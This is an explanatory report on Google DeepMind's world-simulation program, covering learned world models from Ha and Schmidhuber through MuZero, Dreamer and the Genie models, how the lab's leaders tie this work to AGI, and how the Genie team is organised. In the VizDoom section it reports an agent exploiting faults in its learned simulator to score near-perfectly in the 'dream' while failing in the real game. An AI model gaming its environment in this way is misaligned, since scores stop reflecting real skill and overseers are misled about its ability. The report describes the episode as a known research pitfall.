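# Google DeepMind's World-Simulation Program and Its Place in the Lab's AGI Strategy

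## What is a world model, and what had DeepMind built before 2025?

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, builds AI systems that generate worlds in which a person or another AI system can move around. The best known are the Genie models. The newest, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026 as a research preview for selected testers. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, describes it as Google's first real-time world model to generate sound as well as pictures. Two of the lab's researchers, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Their claim raises the questions of whether AGI needs simulated worlds at all, and whether the lab has committed people, computing power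 and money on a scale that matches its leaders' claims.

### Predicting the next state

A world model is a learned estimate of what happens next. Let s stand for the current state of an environment, a for the action an agent takes (an agent is an AI system that chooses actions in an environment to reach a goal), and s′ for the state that follows. The model is the conditional probability

p(s′ | s, a),

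that is, how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and the action. Programmers do not write these probabilities down. A neural network fits them to recorded experience. In the classical version, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set out, a second component predicts the reward the agent collects at each step.

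Take a robot in a world of two rooms. It starts in room A, its charger stands in room B, and it has two moves to get there. The door between the rooms sticks. In the past the robot has shoved the door ten times and got through seven times, so it estimates p(B | A, shove) = 0.7. Room A also contains a key. The robot managed to pick the key up in 18 of 20 attempts (0.9), and with the key in hand it got through the door in 19 of 20 (0.95). It can now compare two plans without touching anything:

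- Shove, and shove again if the first attempt fails: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.
- Pick up the key, then unlock the door: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The robot should shove. Each chain of predicted steps is a rollout, and the robot's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions.

The answer depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Ten shoves are weak evidence, since a fair coin comes up heads seven or more times in ten about 17 percent of the time. If the true chance of getting through is 0.5, shoving twice works only 75 percent of the time and using the key was the better plan. Errors also accumulate over long rollouts. A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step, with independent errors, gets 100 steps in a row right only about 37 percent of the time.

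### Three things with one name

Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists uses ranging from learned simulators for training agents to language models that simulate whole societies. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the definition ambiguous. Judging DeepMind's claim requires separating three meanings.

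An *internal world model* is predictive knowledge held inside an agent. The robot's estimates about the door are an example, and they can be useful even if nobody can view them. A *world simulator* takes an action and produces what someone in the environment would see or hear next, so that a person or a separate agent can act inside it. Genie is a world simulator and contains no policy. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3 receives an agent's actions but no information about the agent's goal.

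A *video generator that takes no actions* turns a prompt or an opening image into a clip. It also predicts what comes next, but it estimates p(next frames | earlier frames, prompt), which has no action variable *a*. A user can write "the robot shoves the door" into the prompt but cannot make the robot try the key instead once the clip is under way.

The line between world models and video generators is not sharp. Yue and colleagues treat a modern video generator as two components, an implicit world model that updates a hidden state and a renderer that turns the state into pictures. On their view, every good video generator contains a world model. They concede that the split is conceptual, because in practice the system is a single mapping from inputs to video, which makes the inner model hard to isolate and test. DeepMind also uses the term "world model" loosely. In one announcement, Parker-Holder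 and Fruchter define world models as systems that let agents predict how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it. The same announcement counts Veo, the lab's family of video generators, as progress in world simulation, although a video generator without actions meets only the first half of that definition.

### From "World Models" to MuZero

The underlying design dates from 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing a controller with a model of its environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes *World Models* (David Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the paper that made the phrase popular, as a revival of that design with better tools. Ha worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research teams. Their agent had three parts. The first compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. The second, a recurrent network that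 carried a running memory, h, from step to step, estimated P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t), the formula above with z and h in place of the state. The third was a very small controller that computed an action from z and h.

In a car-racing game, the controller had 867 adjustable parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the other two parts, so the world model held nearly everything the agent had learned. A controller that received only the compressed picture averaged 632 points. Adding the memory raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The best earlier result was 838.

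Their second experiment is closer to what DeepMind now wants from Genie. It used a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter *Doom*, in which the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained the world model on them. They then trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions, which they called a dream. The controller survived about 900 time steps in the dream and about 1,100 in the real game, which it had not played before. The real game counted as solved at 750.

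This worked only after they had dealt with the agent's cheating. In early runs, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With almost no randomness in the dream, it scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 there but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 scored by random play. Adding randomness made the model's faults harder to exploit and raised the real score to 1,092, but adding still more lowered it to 753. An agent that searches for the best plan under a faulty model is liable to find the faults, so a high score inside a generated world is not by itself evidence of skill.

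Random play had been enough because both games were simple. In a harder game, an unskilled player never reaches most of the world, so the model never learns about it. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore recommended a loop: act, improve the model, retrain the controller, act again. The Dreamer agents used a loop of this kind. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration between the University of Toronto, DeepMind and Google Brain, introduced the first Dreamer, which was trained on imagined sequences of compact states. Because the model doesn't draw images for these sequences, it can run thousands of them in parallel. A second network estimates the rewards beyond the end of each sequence, so the agent takes later rewards into account. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps of experience, while the strongest comparison agent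 without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million.

Later versions widened the range. DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced, reached human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari video games while learning its behaviour purely inside its world model. With DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used one group of settings for more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the building game *Minecraft* from scratch, with no human play to copy. (Dreamer 4, the subject of *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), later got diamonds from recorded play alone.)

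DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2019, went furthest in planning without predicting images. Its predecessor AlphaZero had mastered Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible continuations, using rules supplied by its programmers. MuZero had to learn a substitute for those rules. One function turns the board or screen into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third predicts from each hidden state which moves look promising and how the game is likely to end. MuZero searches over these predictions before each move, running 800 simulations in the board games and 50 in Atari.

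MuZero's hidden state has to support accurate predictions of reward, move choice and outcome. It can omit anything irrelevant to those predictions, so it need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at all three board games. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with about 1,921 percent for the previous best agent.

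Looking ahead helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, searches of up to ten seconds worked as well with the learned model as with the true rules, although training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. MuZero also needed a lot of computation. The DreamerV2 paper estimated that training one MuZero agent on a single graphics processor would take more than two months.

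MuZero is strong evidence that an agent can benefit greatly from a learned model, and that the model doesn't have to produce images. It doesn't explain why DeepMind went on to build models that output only images.

### Why a lab raised on games wanted generated worlds

On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind, which Hassabis had launched in 2010, with its Brain team to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. In a note to staff, Hassabis gave faster progress towards AGI as a reason for the merger (Google DeepMind, 2023). Alba and Love (2023) reported it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race, and quoted chief executive Sundar Pichai on the benefit of putting the talent in one team backed by Google's computing resources. The note does not mention world models, but the merger brought together the two organisations behind most of the work above. Ha had been at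 Brain, MuZero came from DeepMind, and the first Dreamer had authors at both.

DeepMind had made its name with agents trained in worlds that people had written by hand, such as Atari games, Go, and the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which its AlphaStar system played. Agents can train safely in these worlds, and their performance is easy to measure. But the worlds are expensive to build, because someone has to program the rules, draw the objects and design the tasks, and an agent that masters one has mastered only one game. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) identify the shortage of rich and varied training environments as the bottleneck for agents meant to act in many three-dimensional settings. They give no figure for the cost, but the reasoning is plausible. MuZero and the Dreamer agents did not remove the bottleneck, because each learned its model from an environment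 that already existed.

A system that produces a playable world from one picture would let researchers make new training environments on demand and test agents on tasks the agents had not seen in training. In an early demonstration, the Genie 2 team generated a scene with a red door and a blue door and told SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in game worlds, to open each in turn.

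This also explains why the models generate images. SIMA responds to what appears on a screen by pressing keys. Any agent with a camera or a screen can use a generated scene, but no other agent could train on MuZero's hidden states, because they have no meaning outside MuZero. Generated scenes are less reliable than hand-written games, which follow their own rules every time. They follow whatever the network has learned, including the kind of faults that Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited.

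### What the lab means by AGI

DeepMind's most explicit definition of AGI comes from "Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes AGI as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, then replaces that single cutoff with a scale of performance and generality. A system is rated as general only if it reaches the performance threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

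| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero |

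Morris and colleagues gave DeepMind's most famous systems their highest rating for narrow AI. Among general systems, they rated the leading language models of September 2023 as "Emerging". They think "Competent AGI" best matches what most earlier writers meant by "AGI".

Two of Morris and colleagues' principles bear on world models. The first is that AGI depends on what a system can do, whatever its mechanism. The second is that AGI does not require physical skill, although they allow that experience in a physical world may be necessary for some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks demand. The lab's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), keeps to the first principle. It proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing their scores with those of a representative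 sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It lists planning as an ability to measure, under "executive functions", but does not prescribe how to build it. A system developed without a world simulator could pass, so the lab's case for Genie is a claim about how to reach AGI and not part of its definition.

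## What have DeepMind's leaders said about world models and AGI?

Google DeepMind's leaders have long argued that world models lead towards AGI, but some of their claims are stronger than others. The robot with the sticking door illustrates the differences. A key is *useful* to the robot if it helps at all. It is a *stepping stone* if it lies on a route to the charger, perhaps one of several. It is on the *critical path* if the robot cannot finish its chosen plan without it. (In project management, the critical path is the chain of tasks in which any delay delays the whole project.) The key is *necessary* only if the door opens no other way.

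The claim that AGI must understand the physical world is a strong one, but it doesn't imply that AGI needs Genie, since a system might gain that understanding without a simulator.

### The Genie announcements and the job listings

In December 2024, Parker-Holder and colleagues, including Hassabis, presented Genie 2 as "the path to solving a structural problem", namely how to train embodied agents (agents that act through a body, real or simulated) safely and with the breadth that AGI requires. Their wording, "the path" rather than "a path", is stronger than that of any later Genie announcement. They also said the research was at an early stage, with much to improve in both the agents and the worlds.

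In January 2025, Tim Brooks, who had led work on OpenAI's video generator Sora, was hiring for DeepMind's new world-simulation team. One of the job listings used a project-management term, describing scaling up pretraining on video and multimodal data as "on the critical path" to AGI. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, and multimodal data combines text, pictures, sound and video. Heise's *World simulation* has the milder phrase "critical step on the path" because heise translated the English into German and then back.

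That sentence is about training on video, which could serve Veo and Gemini as much as Genie. The listings' claims about world models themselves were more modest. World models "will power numerous domains", including visual reasoning, planning for embodied agents and live entertainment, according to a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google's DeepMind is recruiting AI researchers to advance world model development* (2025).

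On 20 May 2025, Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, wrote in Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* that the lab was trying to invent the breakthroughs "necessary" for AGI. He gave this as the reason for extending Gemini 2.5 Pro into a "world model" that could plan and imagine new experiences by simulating parts of the world, as he thinks the brain does. He listed Genie 2 among the steps towards this internal world model. He called making Gemini a world model "a critical step" towards a universal AI assistant, software that understands a user's situation and acts on the user's behalf across devices. He did not quite write that AGI needs Gemini to be a world model, though a reader could infer it by combining his remarks about AGI and the assistant.

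In their August 2025 post on Genie 3, research scientist Parker-Holder and research director Fruchter called world models "a key stepping stone". Later in the post, they went further and said they expected the technology to play "a critical role as we push toward AGI". They had made the stepping-stone argument to reporters before the launch, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*.

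Each of them also gave an interview that month. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that his team had lacked environments rich enough to reach "the level of generality required for AGI". That makes the lack of rich environments a bottleneck on the critical path of the lab's own plan. A TechCrunch report excerpted in Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI* paraphrases Fruchter as calling the training of agents for general-purpose tasks essential to reaching AGI. This claim does not establish whether those agents must learn in generated worlds.

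In January 2026 Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers through a web app, Project Genie. Two product managers and a creative director announced the release in *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026). They wrote that "building AGI requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world", and contrasted such systems with the lab's earlier agents for chess and Go. This requirement is again about agents. They said more loosely that Genie 3 helps to meet the challenge and "support our AGI mission".

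Elsewhere, the Genie team has hardly changed its wording. Two of its members, Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer, repeated Parker-Holder and Fruchter's phrase in the abstract of a December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The phrase was also on the Genie 3 product page, Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, in early 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the next model in *Genie 4* on 27 October, and the phrase was then on that model's page too, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*.

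The wording around the phrase did change, with the emphasis moving from variety towards realism. In August 2025, DeepMind described world models as the stepping stone because they gave agents an unlimited curriculum. On both 2026 product pages, the stepping stone is the ability to explore "an unlimited range of realistic environments". The Genie 4 page adds that "truer-to-life" worlds bring agents closer to working in the physical world.

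### Hassabis, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu

Of DeepMind's leaders, Hassabis has said most directly that AGI will need world models. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, interviewed him on 19 May 2026, a few hours after he spoke at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. "An AGI is going to have to understand the physical world," Hassabis said. He then imagined an AI that plans in pictures instead of words, as people sometimes do. He said AIs might find a way around this, but that it was "almost certainly going to be needed".

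A month later, at the Cannes advertising festival, Hassabis used the point to argue against a rival approach. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *现代AI九成突破都来自我们* (2026), he doubted that models which improve themselves through text and code alone can reach AGI, and gave Mythos, from the rival lab Anthropic, as an example. He argued that intelligence has to perceive and understand the physical world, so models need to learn from video. Phoenix paraphrased an English conversation in Chinese, and his original wording may have been softer. Hassabis also had a reason to emphasize the contrast that week, because Google's shares had just fallen by nearly 7 percent after competitors hired away two of its best-known researchers.

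Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Gemini, agrees that video matters but doesn't put world models first. In 凤凰网's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), an interview recorded the day after the conference and published on the same site, he described world models as a way for an AI system to understand the world, which he distinguished from making better video. But in the site's summary of his views, the most important thing that today's systems lack is the ability to keep learning from real experience.

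The views of Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the lab in August 2026, are harder to determine. The Information describes *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* as a conversation about Google's AI strategy and the arrival of autonomous systems. In *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, Montti (2026) summarises an interview with the head of the lab about Gemini's move from answering questions to getting things done. Neither summary mentions world models. Such short summaries are weak evidence of what he thinks, and the Genie 3 and Genie 4 teams both thank him for guidance, but none of the statements in the table below is his.

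### How many claim necessity?

| Date | Speaker | Wording | What the claim is about | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Dec 2024 | Parker-Holder and colleagues | "the path to solving a structural problem" | Genie 2 | Critical path |
| Jan 2025 | Job listing | "on the critical path" | Pretraining on video and multimodal data | Critical path |
| Jan 2025 | Job listing | "will power numerous domains" | World models | Useful |
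| 20 May 2025 | Hassabis, chief executive | "a critical step" | Gemini as a world model, for a universal assistant | Critical path |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Parker-Holder and Fruchter, Genie 3 leads | "a key stepping stone" | World models | Stepping stone |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Parker-Holder and Fruchter | "a critical role" | Genie 3's technology | Critical path |
| Aug 2025 | Fruchter | "essential" (paraphrase) | Training agents for general-purpose tasks | Necessary |
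| Aug 2025 | Parker-Holder | "required for AGI" | Generality, held back by a shortage of environments | Critical path |
| Dec 2025 | Ball and Spencer, Genie researchers | "a key stepping stone" | World models | Stepping stone |
| 29 Jan 2026 | Rivas and colleagues, product and creative leads | "building AGI requires" | Systems that can handle the real world's diversity | Necessary |
| Early 2026 | Genie 3 page, unsigned | "a key stepping stone" | Exploring unlimited realistic environments | Stepping stone |
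| 19 May 2026 | Hassabis | "going to have to" | Understanding the physical world | Necessary |
| 19 May 2026 | Hassabis | "almost certainly going to be needed" | Planning in pictures | Necessary, with a hedge |
| 20 May 2026 | Vinyals, Gemini co-lead | Paraphrase in Chinese | World models as a source of understanding | Useful |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | Paraphrase in Chinese | Understanding the physical world | Necessary |
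| Oct 2026 | Genie 4 page, unsigned | "a key stepping stone" | Exploring unlimited realistic environments | Stepping stone |

Five of the sixteen statements claim that something is necessary for AGI, and none of the five is about a world simulator. Hassabis made three of them, and the other two concern agents. Statements about Genie or world models in general usually call them a stepping stone, and the strongest claim is that they are on the critical path. This report relies on paraphrases of Fruchter's statement and of Hassabis's remarks in Cannes.

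Some of these grades are open to dispute. "A critical role" may mean only an important one, which would make that claim weaker. The Genie 2 announcement could be graded as stronger, because read strictly it says that AGI requires breadth and that Genie 2 is *the* path to it. That reading would yield one claim that a simulator is necessary for AGI, though the post prefaces the sentence with "we believe".

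The statements vary more by speaker than by date. The Genie team softened its wording from "the path" to "a key stepping stone" within eight months, then kept that phrase for more than a year. Hassabis seems to have moved the other way, calling world models a critical step in 2025 and a necessity in 2026. But in 2025 he was discussing how to turn Gemini into an assistant, and in 2026 what any AGI must understand, so it is unclear whether his view became stronger.

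Journalists have sometimes made a stronger claim than the lab did. IBTimes UK wrote in *Genie 3 Is Here* that the lab believes world models are "essential for reaching AGI", and a few lines later used the sentence about a stepping stone as support. SiliconANGLE reported that one of the January 2025 listings called world models key to building AGI, but the "critical path" sentence was about pretraining on video and multimodal data.

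### Training grounds and physical understanding

The speakers give two reasons for their claims, and each assigns a world model a different job.

The Genie team wants to end the shortage of training environments. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that his group ran into this shortage in 2022, while training general agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and reward. The group then had the "crazy idea" of training a model to generate environments. Language models and text-to-image models were advancing quickly, and the group expected video to come next, then interactive video.

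Besides supplying new tasks, such a model lets researchers run comparisons that are hard to arrange in reality. Genie 2 can start repeatedly from the same frame and show the results of different actions. With Genie 3, researchers can change the weather or add a character by typing a prompt, which exposes an agent to unexpected situations. Because the simulator is separate from the agent, the agent can run without Genie once training ends.

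Hassabis wants AI to have knowledge that text doesn't contain. In Cannes he connected this idea to his 2007 research on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and described human imagination as a physical simulator. He thinks smart glasses and robots will be practical only once AI systems can perceive and understand their surroundings. Vinyals similarly thinks that language models have already absorbed most of what people have written down, while pictures and video hold a different kind of knowledge, and that AI has not yet had its "GPT moment" with them. Hassabis also told Albergotti that Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is testing models that give its cars a kind of "imagination" for dangerous or unpredictable situations. In all of these accounts, the world model is part of the intelligent system, which would lose the ability without it.

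Either reason could hold without the other. A model might learn a great deal of physics from video without generating a world for another agent to enter, and an agent might become more versatile by practising in generated worlds whose physics is only roughly right. Evidence that agents improve inside Genie would therefore do little to support Hassabis's argument, and evidence that Gemini understands physics would do little to support Parker-Holder's. The Genie 4 page connects the two reasons by presenting lifelike physics as what makes the training worlds valuable.

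### Is it marketing?

Four days after the Genie 4 announcement, the columnist Eric Hal Schwartz complained in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* that Google seemed incapable of announcing an impressive result without "dragging" AGI into the conversation. He thought the technology extraordinary and acknowledged that there was science behind the AGI claim, but called himself sceptical, "or perhaps cynical". The headline also raises an objection to the claim itself, that making convincing fake worlds doesn't show that an AI understands the real one.

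A good deal of evidence supports Schwartz. The lab used nearly the same sentence for Genie 3 and Genie 4, although the two models differ in sound, physics and control. Nobody has quantified the claim or named a result that would count against it. On the Google DeepMind page for Genie 4, it comes after demonstrations with stained-glass landscapes, axolotls and dragon riders, and the list of future applications starts with filmmaking and ends with training agents. The lab also promises "an infinite playground for robotics simulations" there, although the model currently supports around a minute of continuous interaction. Google also has a commercial interest in promoting Genie 4, which it offers to eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers and to developers through the Gemini API.

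AGI language at Google's product events is also deliberate. Hassabis closed the 2026 developer conference by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti that there had been some debate about the line beforehand, and that he chose it because he wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking.

The lab's record is evidence against part of the complaint. Parker-Holder and colleagues tied Genie 2 to AGI in December 2024, more than a year before Google had a Genie product for subscribers. The January 2025 job listings were aimed at engineers rather than customers, though recruitment is also a kind of advertising. Parker-Holder traced the motive back to 2022, but he did so in 2025, when he had a model to promote.

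The announcements also describe a mechanism, and the lab has demonstrated parts of it. SIMA followed instructions inside worlds generated by Genie 2 and Genie 3. For Genie 4, the team had the language model Gemini 4 Argon write a detailed plan for a robotics task and feed the steps to Genie as captions while the scene was running. These demonstrations show that the systems can work together, but not that an agent improves by training in a generated world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented their SIMA trial only as a check of compatibility "for future agent training". The lab also publishes its models' faults alongside its claims. The faults listed for Genie 4 include objects that change or drift over time and difficulty simulating several independent agents at once.

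On this evidence, the lab probably believed the claim before it had a product to promote, so Schwartz is only half right about the motive. His complaint is stronger if it is about vagueness, since almost any result would be compatible with the phrase "a key stepping stone".

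## Who does the world-model work, and how is it organised?

DeepMind described Genie 3 and Genie 4 in nearly the same words, but different people introduced them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter signed the Genie 3 announcement in August 2025. Raia Hadsell, Diego Rivas and Hang Qi signed the one for Genie 4 almost fifteen months later. In between, the researcher who was building DeepMind's new world-simulation team left for Meta, and Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day.

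The best public evidence of who does the work is the list of credits DeepMind attaches to each model. These lists name the contributors and sometimes give their roles, but they rarely show who reports to whom.

### The team Tim Brooks announced

Brooks said on 3 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, where he had spent two years on Sora, to join DeepMind and work on "video generation and world simulators". He had led Sora's development with William Peebles, according to CCStartup (2024). Hassabis publicly welcomed him and wrote that they would make "the long-standing dream of a world simulator a reality".

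DeepMind was interested in simulating the real world before it hired Brooks. Outlook Business quotes a DeepMind paper from the year before, which said a real-world simulator could be used to make controllable content for games and films, and to train embodied agents entirely in simulation before deploying them in the real world. But Brooks was known mostly for video, and The Decoder thought his move might show that Google wanted to strengthen its video generation after Sora had put pressure on competitors.

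On 6 January 2025, Brooks wrote on X and LinkedIn that DeepMind had "ambitious plans to make massive generative models that simulate the world" and that he was hiring for a new team with that mission. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was looking for engineers and scientists. According to the job listings, the team would solve "critical new problems", scale its models to "the highest levels of compute", build tools for "real-time interactive generation" on top of those models, and study how to combine them with multimodal models such as Gemini.

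The team was to collaborate with the Gemini, Veo and Genie teams and build on their work, according to Techzine's *Google DeepMind is working on AI that can simulate the physical world*. Gizmodo's *Google Wants to Simulate the World With AI* guessed from the links to Veo and Genie that video games would be an early target.

The new team's work overlapped heavily with Genie. Parker-Holder's group had presented Genie 2, which generated interactive three-dimensional worlds, only a month before. As described in the listings, the new team differed in scale and subject. It was to build models of "the physical world", while most of Genie 2's demonstrations looked like video games.

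Brooks stayed at DeepMind for less than a year. TIME reported in October 2025 that, according to his LinkedIn profile, he had been working at Meta's Superintelligence Labs since September, about eleven months after he announced his move to DeepMind and eight months after he announced the team. TIME suggested that Meta might be stepping up its own world-model work.

What happened to his team is not publicly known. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a new leader, a merger or a closure, and no paper or product seems to have come out under the team's name.

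The credits suggest that Brooks did not lead the work on Genie 3. It came out seven months after the job listings and about a month before he started at Meta, and it was the kind of system the listings described, since people could explore its worlds in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list 23 people who made key research and engineering contributions and another 50 who helped to develop components, and Brooks is in neither group. He appears in the last paragraph of acknowledgements, among people thanked for "insights and support". He is not in the credits on the Genie 4 page.

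That is fairly strong evidence that Brooks did not run Genie 3, but much weaker evidence that the people he hired did not work on it, because some of them could be among the 23 key contributors. Eleven of the 23 are not in the credits for Genie 2, and DeepMind does not say which teams those eleven came from.

The Genie group completed at least two of the new team's tasks. Genie 2 could run in real time only in a reduced version with lower image quality, while Genie 3 ran at 24 frames per second. Genie 4 then added Gemini models to interpret prompts and plan events inside the generated world. The Genie group also adopted the team's term "world simulation". The Genie 3 announcement and the Genie 4 page both have the heading "Towards world simulation", and Hadsell and colleagues subtitled their announcement "A new generation of world simulation".

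One explanation is that the Genie group took over the mission of Brooks's team, and perhaps some of its staff, when Brooks left or earlier. Another is that Brooks's team never became substantial, and that Parker-Holder's group would have reached real-time generation anyway, since he says it had been working towards generated worlds since 2022. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, given how the Genie credits grew after September 2025, but no public evidence settles the question.

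### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Parker-Holder and colleagues gave an unusually clear account of who did what on Genie 2. Parker-Holder led the project, Stephen Spencer was the technical lead, and 13 others contributed. Two teams that build agents, Vlad Mnih's Generalist Agents team and the SIMA team, also took part. Tim Rocktäschel, Satinder Singh and Adrian Bolton coordinated, managed and advised the whole project. The agent-building teams' involvement fits the Genie team's stated reason for its work, that its agents needed more places to train.

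The group widened for Genie 3. Eight of the model's 23 key contributors had also contributed to Genie 2. Fruchter, who had only advised on Genie 2, was one of the two people who signed the Genie 3 announcement.

The Genie 4 page lists more than 90 core contributors, up from 23 key contributors for Genie 3. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because Genie 3 had 50 further helpers and DeepMind may have used "core" more loosely than "key". But about three-quarters of the core contributors do not appear anywhere in the credits published with Genie 3. Most of the list is alphabetical, but the first seven names are not: Qi, Rivas, Aleksander Hołyński, Inbar Mosseri, Parker-Holder, Fruchter and Tejas Kulkarni. In research credits, that usually means these people led the work, although DeepMind does not say so explicitly.

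| Person | Genie 2 (December 2024) | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Parker-Holder | Project lead | Key contributor, signed the announcement | Core contributor, among the first seven |
| Stephen Spencer | Technical lead | Key contributor | Core contributor |
| Shlomi Fruchter | Adviser | Key contributor, signed the announcement | Core contributor, among the first seven |
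| Aleksander Hołyński | Not listed | Key contributor | Core contributor, among the first seven |
| Inbar Mosseri | Not listed | Guidance | Core contributor, among the first seven |
| Diego Rivas | Not listed | Key contributor, added after launch | Core contributor, signed the announcement |
| Hang Qi | Not listed | Thanked, added after launch | Core contributor, signed the announcement |
| Raia Hadsell | Adviser | Guidance | Guidance, signed the announcement |
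| Tim Rocktäschel | Coordinator and adviser | Guidance | Not listed |
| Harris Chan | Generalist Agents team | Thanked | Core contributor |
| Frederic Besse, Tim Harley | SIMA team | Thanked for lending SIMA | Not listed |
| Tim Brooks | Thanked | Thanked | Not listed |

The people who build Genie have mostly stayed. Seven were main contributors to all three models: Parker-Holder, Spencer, Philip Ball, Kristian Holsheimer, Christos Kaplanis, Guy Scully and Jeremy Shar. Sixteen of the 23 key contributors to Genie 3 are core contributors to Genie 4. Some agent researchers have also joined the core team. Three of the six people credited under Mnih on Genie 2 (Chan, Maxime Gazeau and Luyu Wang) are now core contributors to Genie 4.

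There was more turnover among the people overseeing the project. DeepMind thanked 11 people for guidance on Genie 3. Four of them, Hadsell, Aäron van den Oord, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, have the same role on Genie 4, and Mosseri became a core contributor. The other six are not listed in the Genie 4 credits, including all three people who had coordinated Genie 2. Rivas, who is second on the list of core contributors, is a product manager. So Genie has moved from being run by agent researchers towards giving product staff a prominent place, as one would expect once Google had subscribers using it.

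Some of this happened well before Genie 4. The launch credits for Genie 3 mention neither Qi nor Rivas. By March 2026 DeepMind had revised the credits on the Genie 3 product page to list Rivas as a key contributor and thank 16 more people, including Qi. Twelve of the 16 later became core contributors to Genie 4. They therefore joined, or at least first received credit, between August 2025 and March 2026. Google opened Project Genie to subscribers in that period, which could by itself explain the added staff. The period also came just after Brooks left, so some of them could be former members of his team, although none of the 16 has a known connection to it.

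SIMA seems to be a separate group that works with Genie when it needs to. The Genie 3 credits thank Besse, Harley and their colleagues for letting the Genie group use a recent SIMA agent, which suggests that they are two teams. The Genie 4 page mentions SIMA only as an example of an agent that could learn in the generated worlds. The page's new demonstration pairs Genie with Gemini Robotics, the lab's models for controlling robots.

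The boundary with the Veo team is harder to locate. The Genie credits do not identify anyone as a member of that team. They list Fruchter first as an adviser and later as a leading contributor on Genie, but mention no role for him on Veo. Genie 4 uses Gemini Omni, another of the lab's generative models, to keep its worlds close to real appearance and behaviour, but a team can use a model without sharing staff with the team that made it.

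### How Tejas Kulkarni came back

Kulkarni, the seventh name on the Genie 4 list, returned to DeepMind through an acquisition nine months earlier. He had worked at the lab before co-founding Common Sense Machines, a Massachusetts startup with about twelve employees. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* reports that Google bought the company in January 2026 and, citing The Information, that its team was joining DeepMind. Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented the startup, confirms that Google was the buyer.

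His company had taken a different technical approach. Its platform, Cube, turns sketches, photographs or text into textured 3D meshes, surfaces made of small polygons that a game engine can load. A mesh fixes an object's shape explicitly, so the object is still there when the player turns around. Genie 3 instead creates its worlds frame by frame, without stored geometry. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argued that this made them more dynamic than worlds that depend on an explicit 3D representation.

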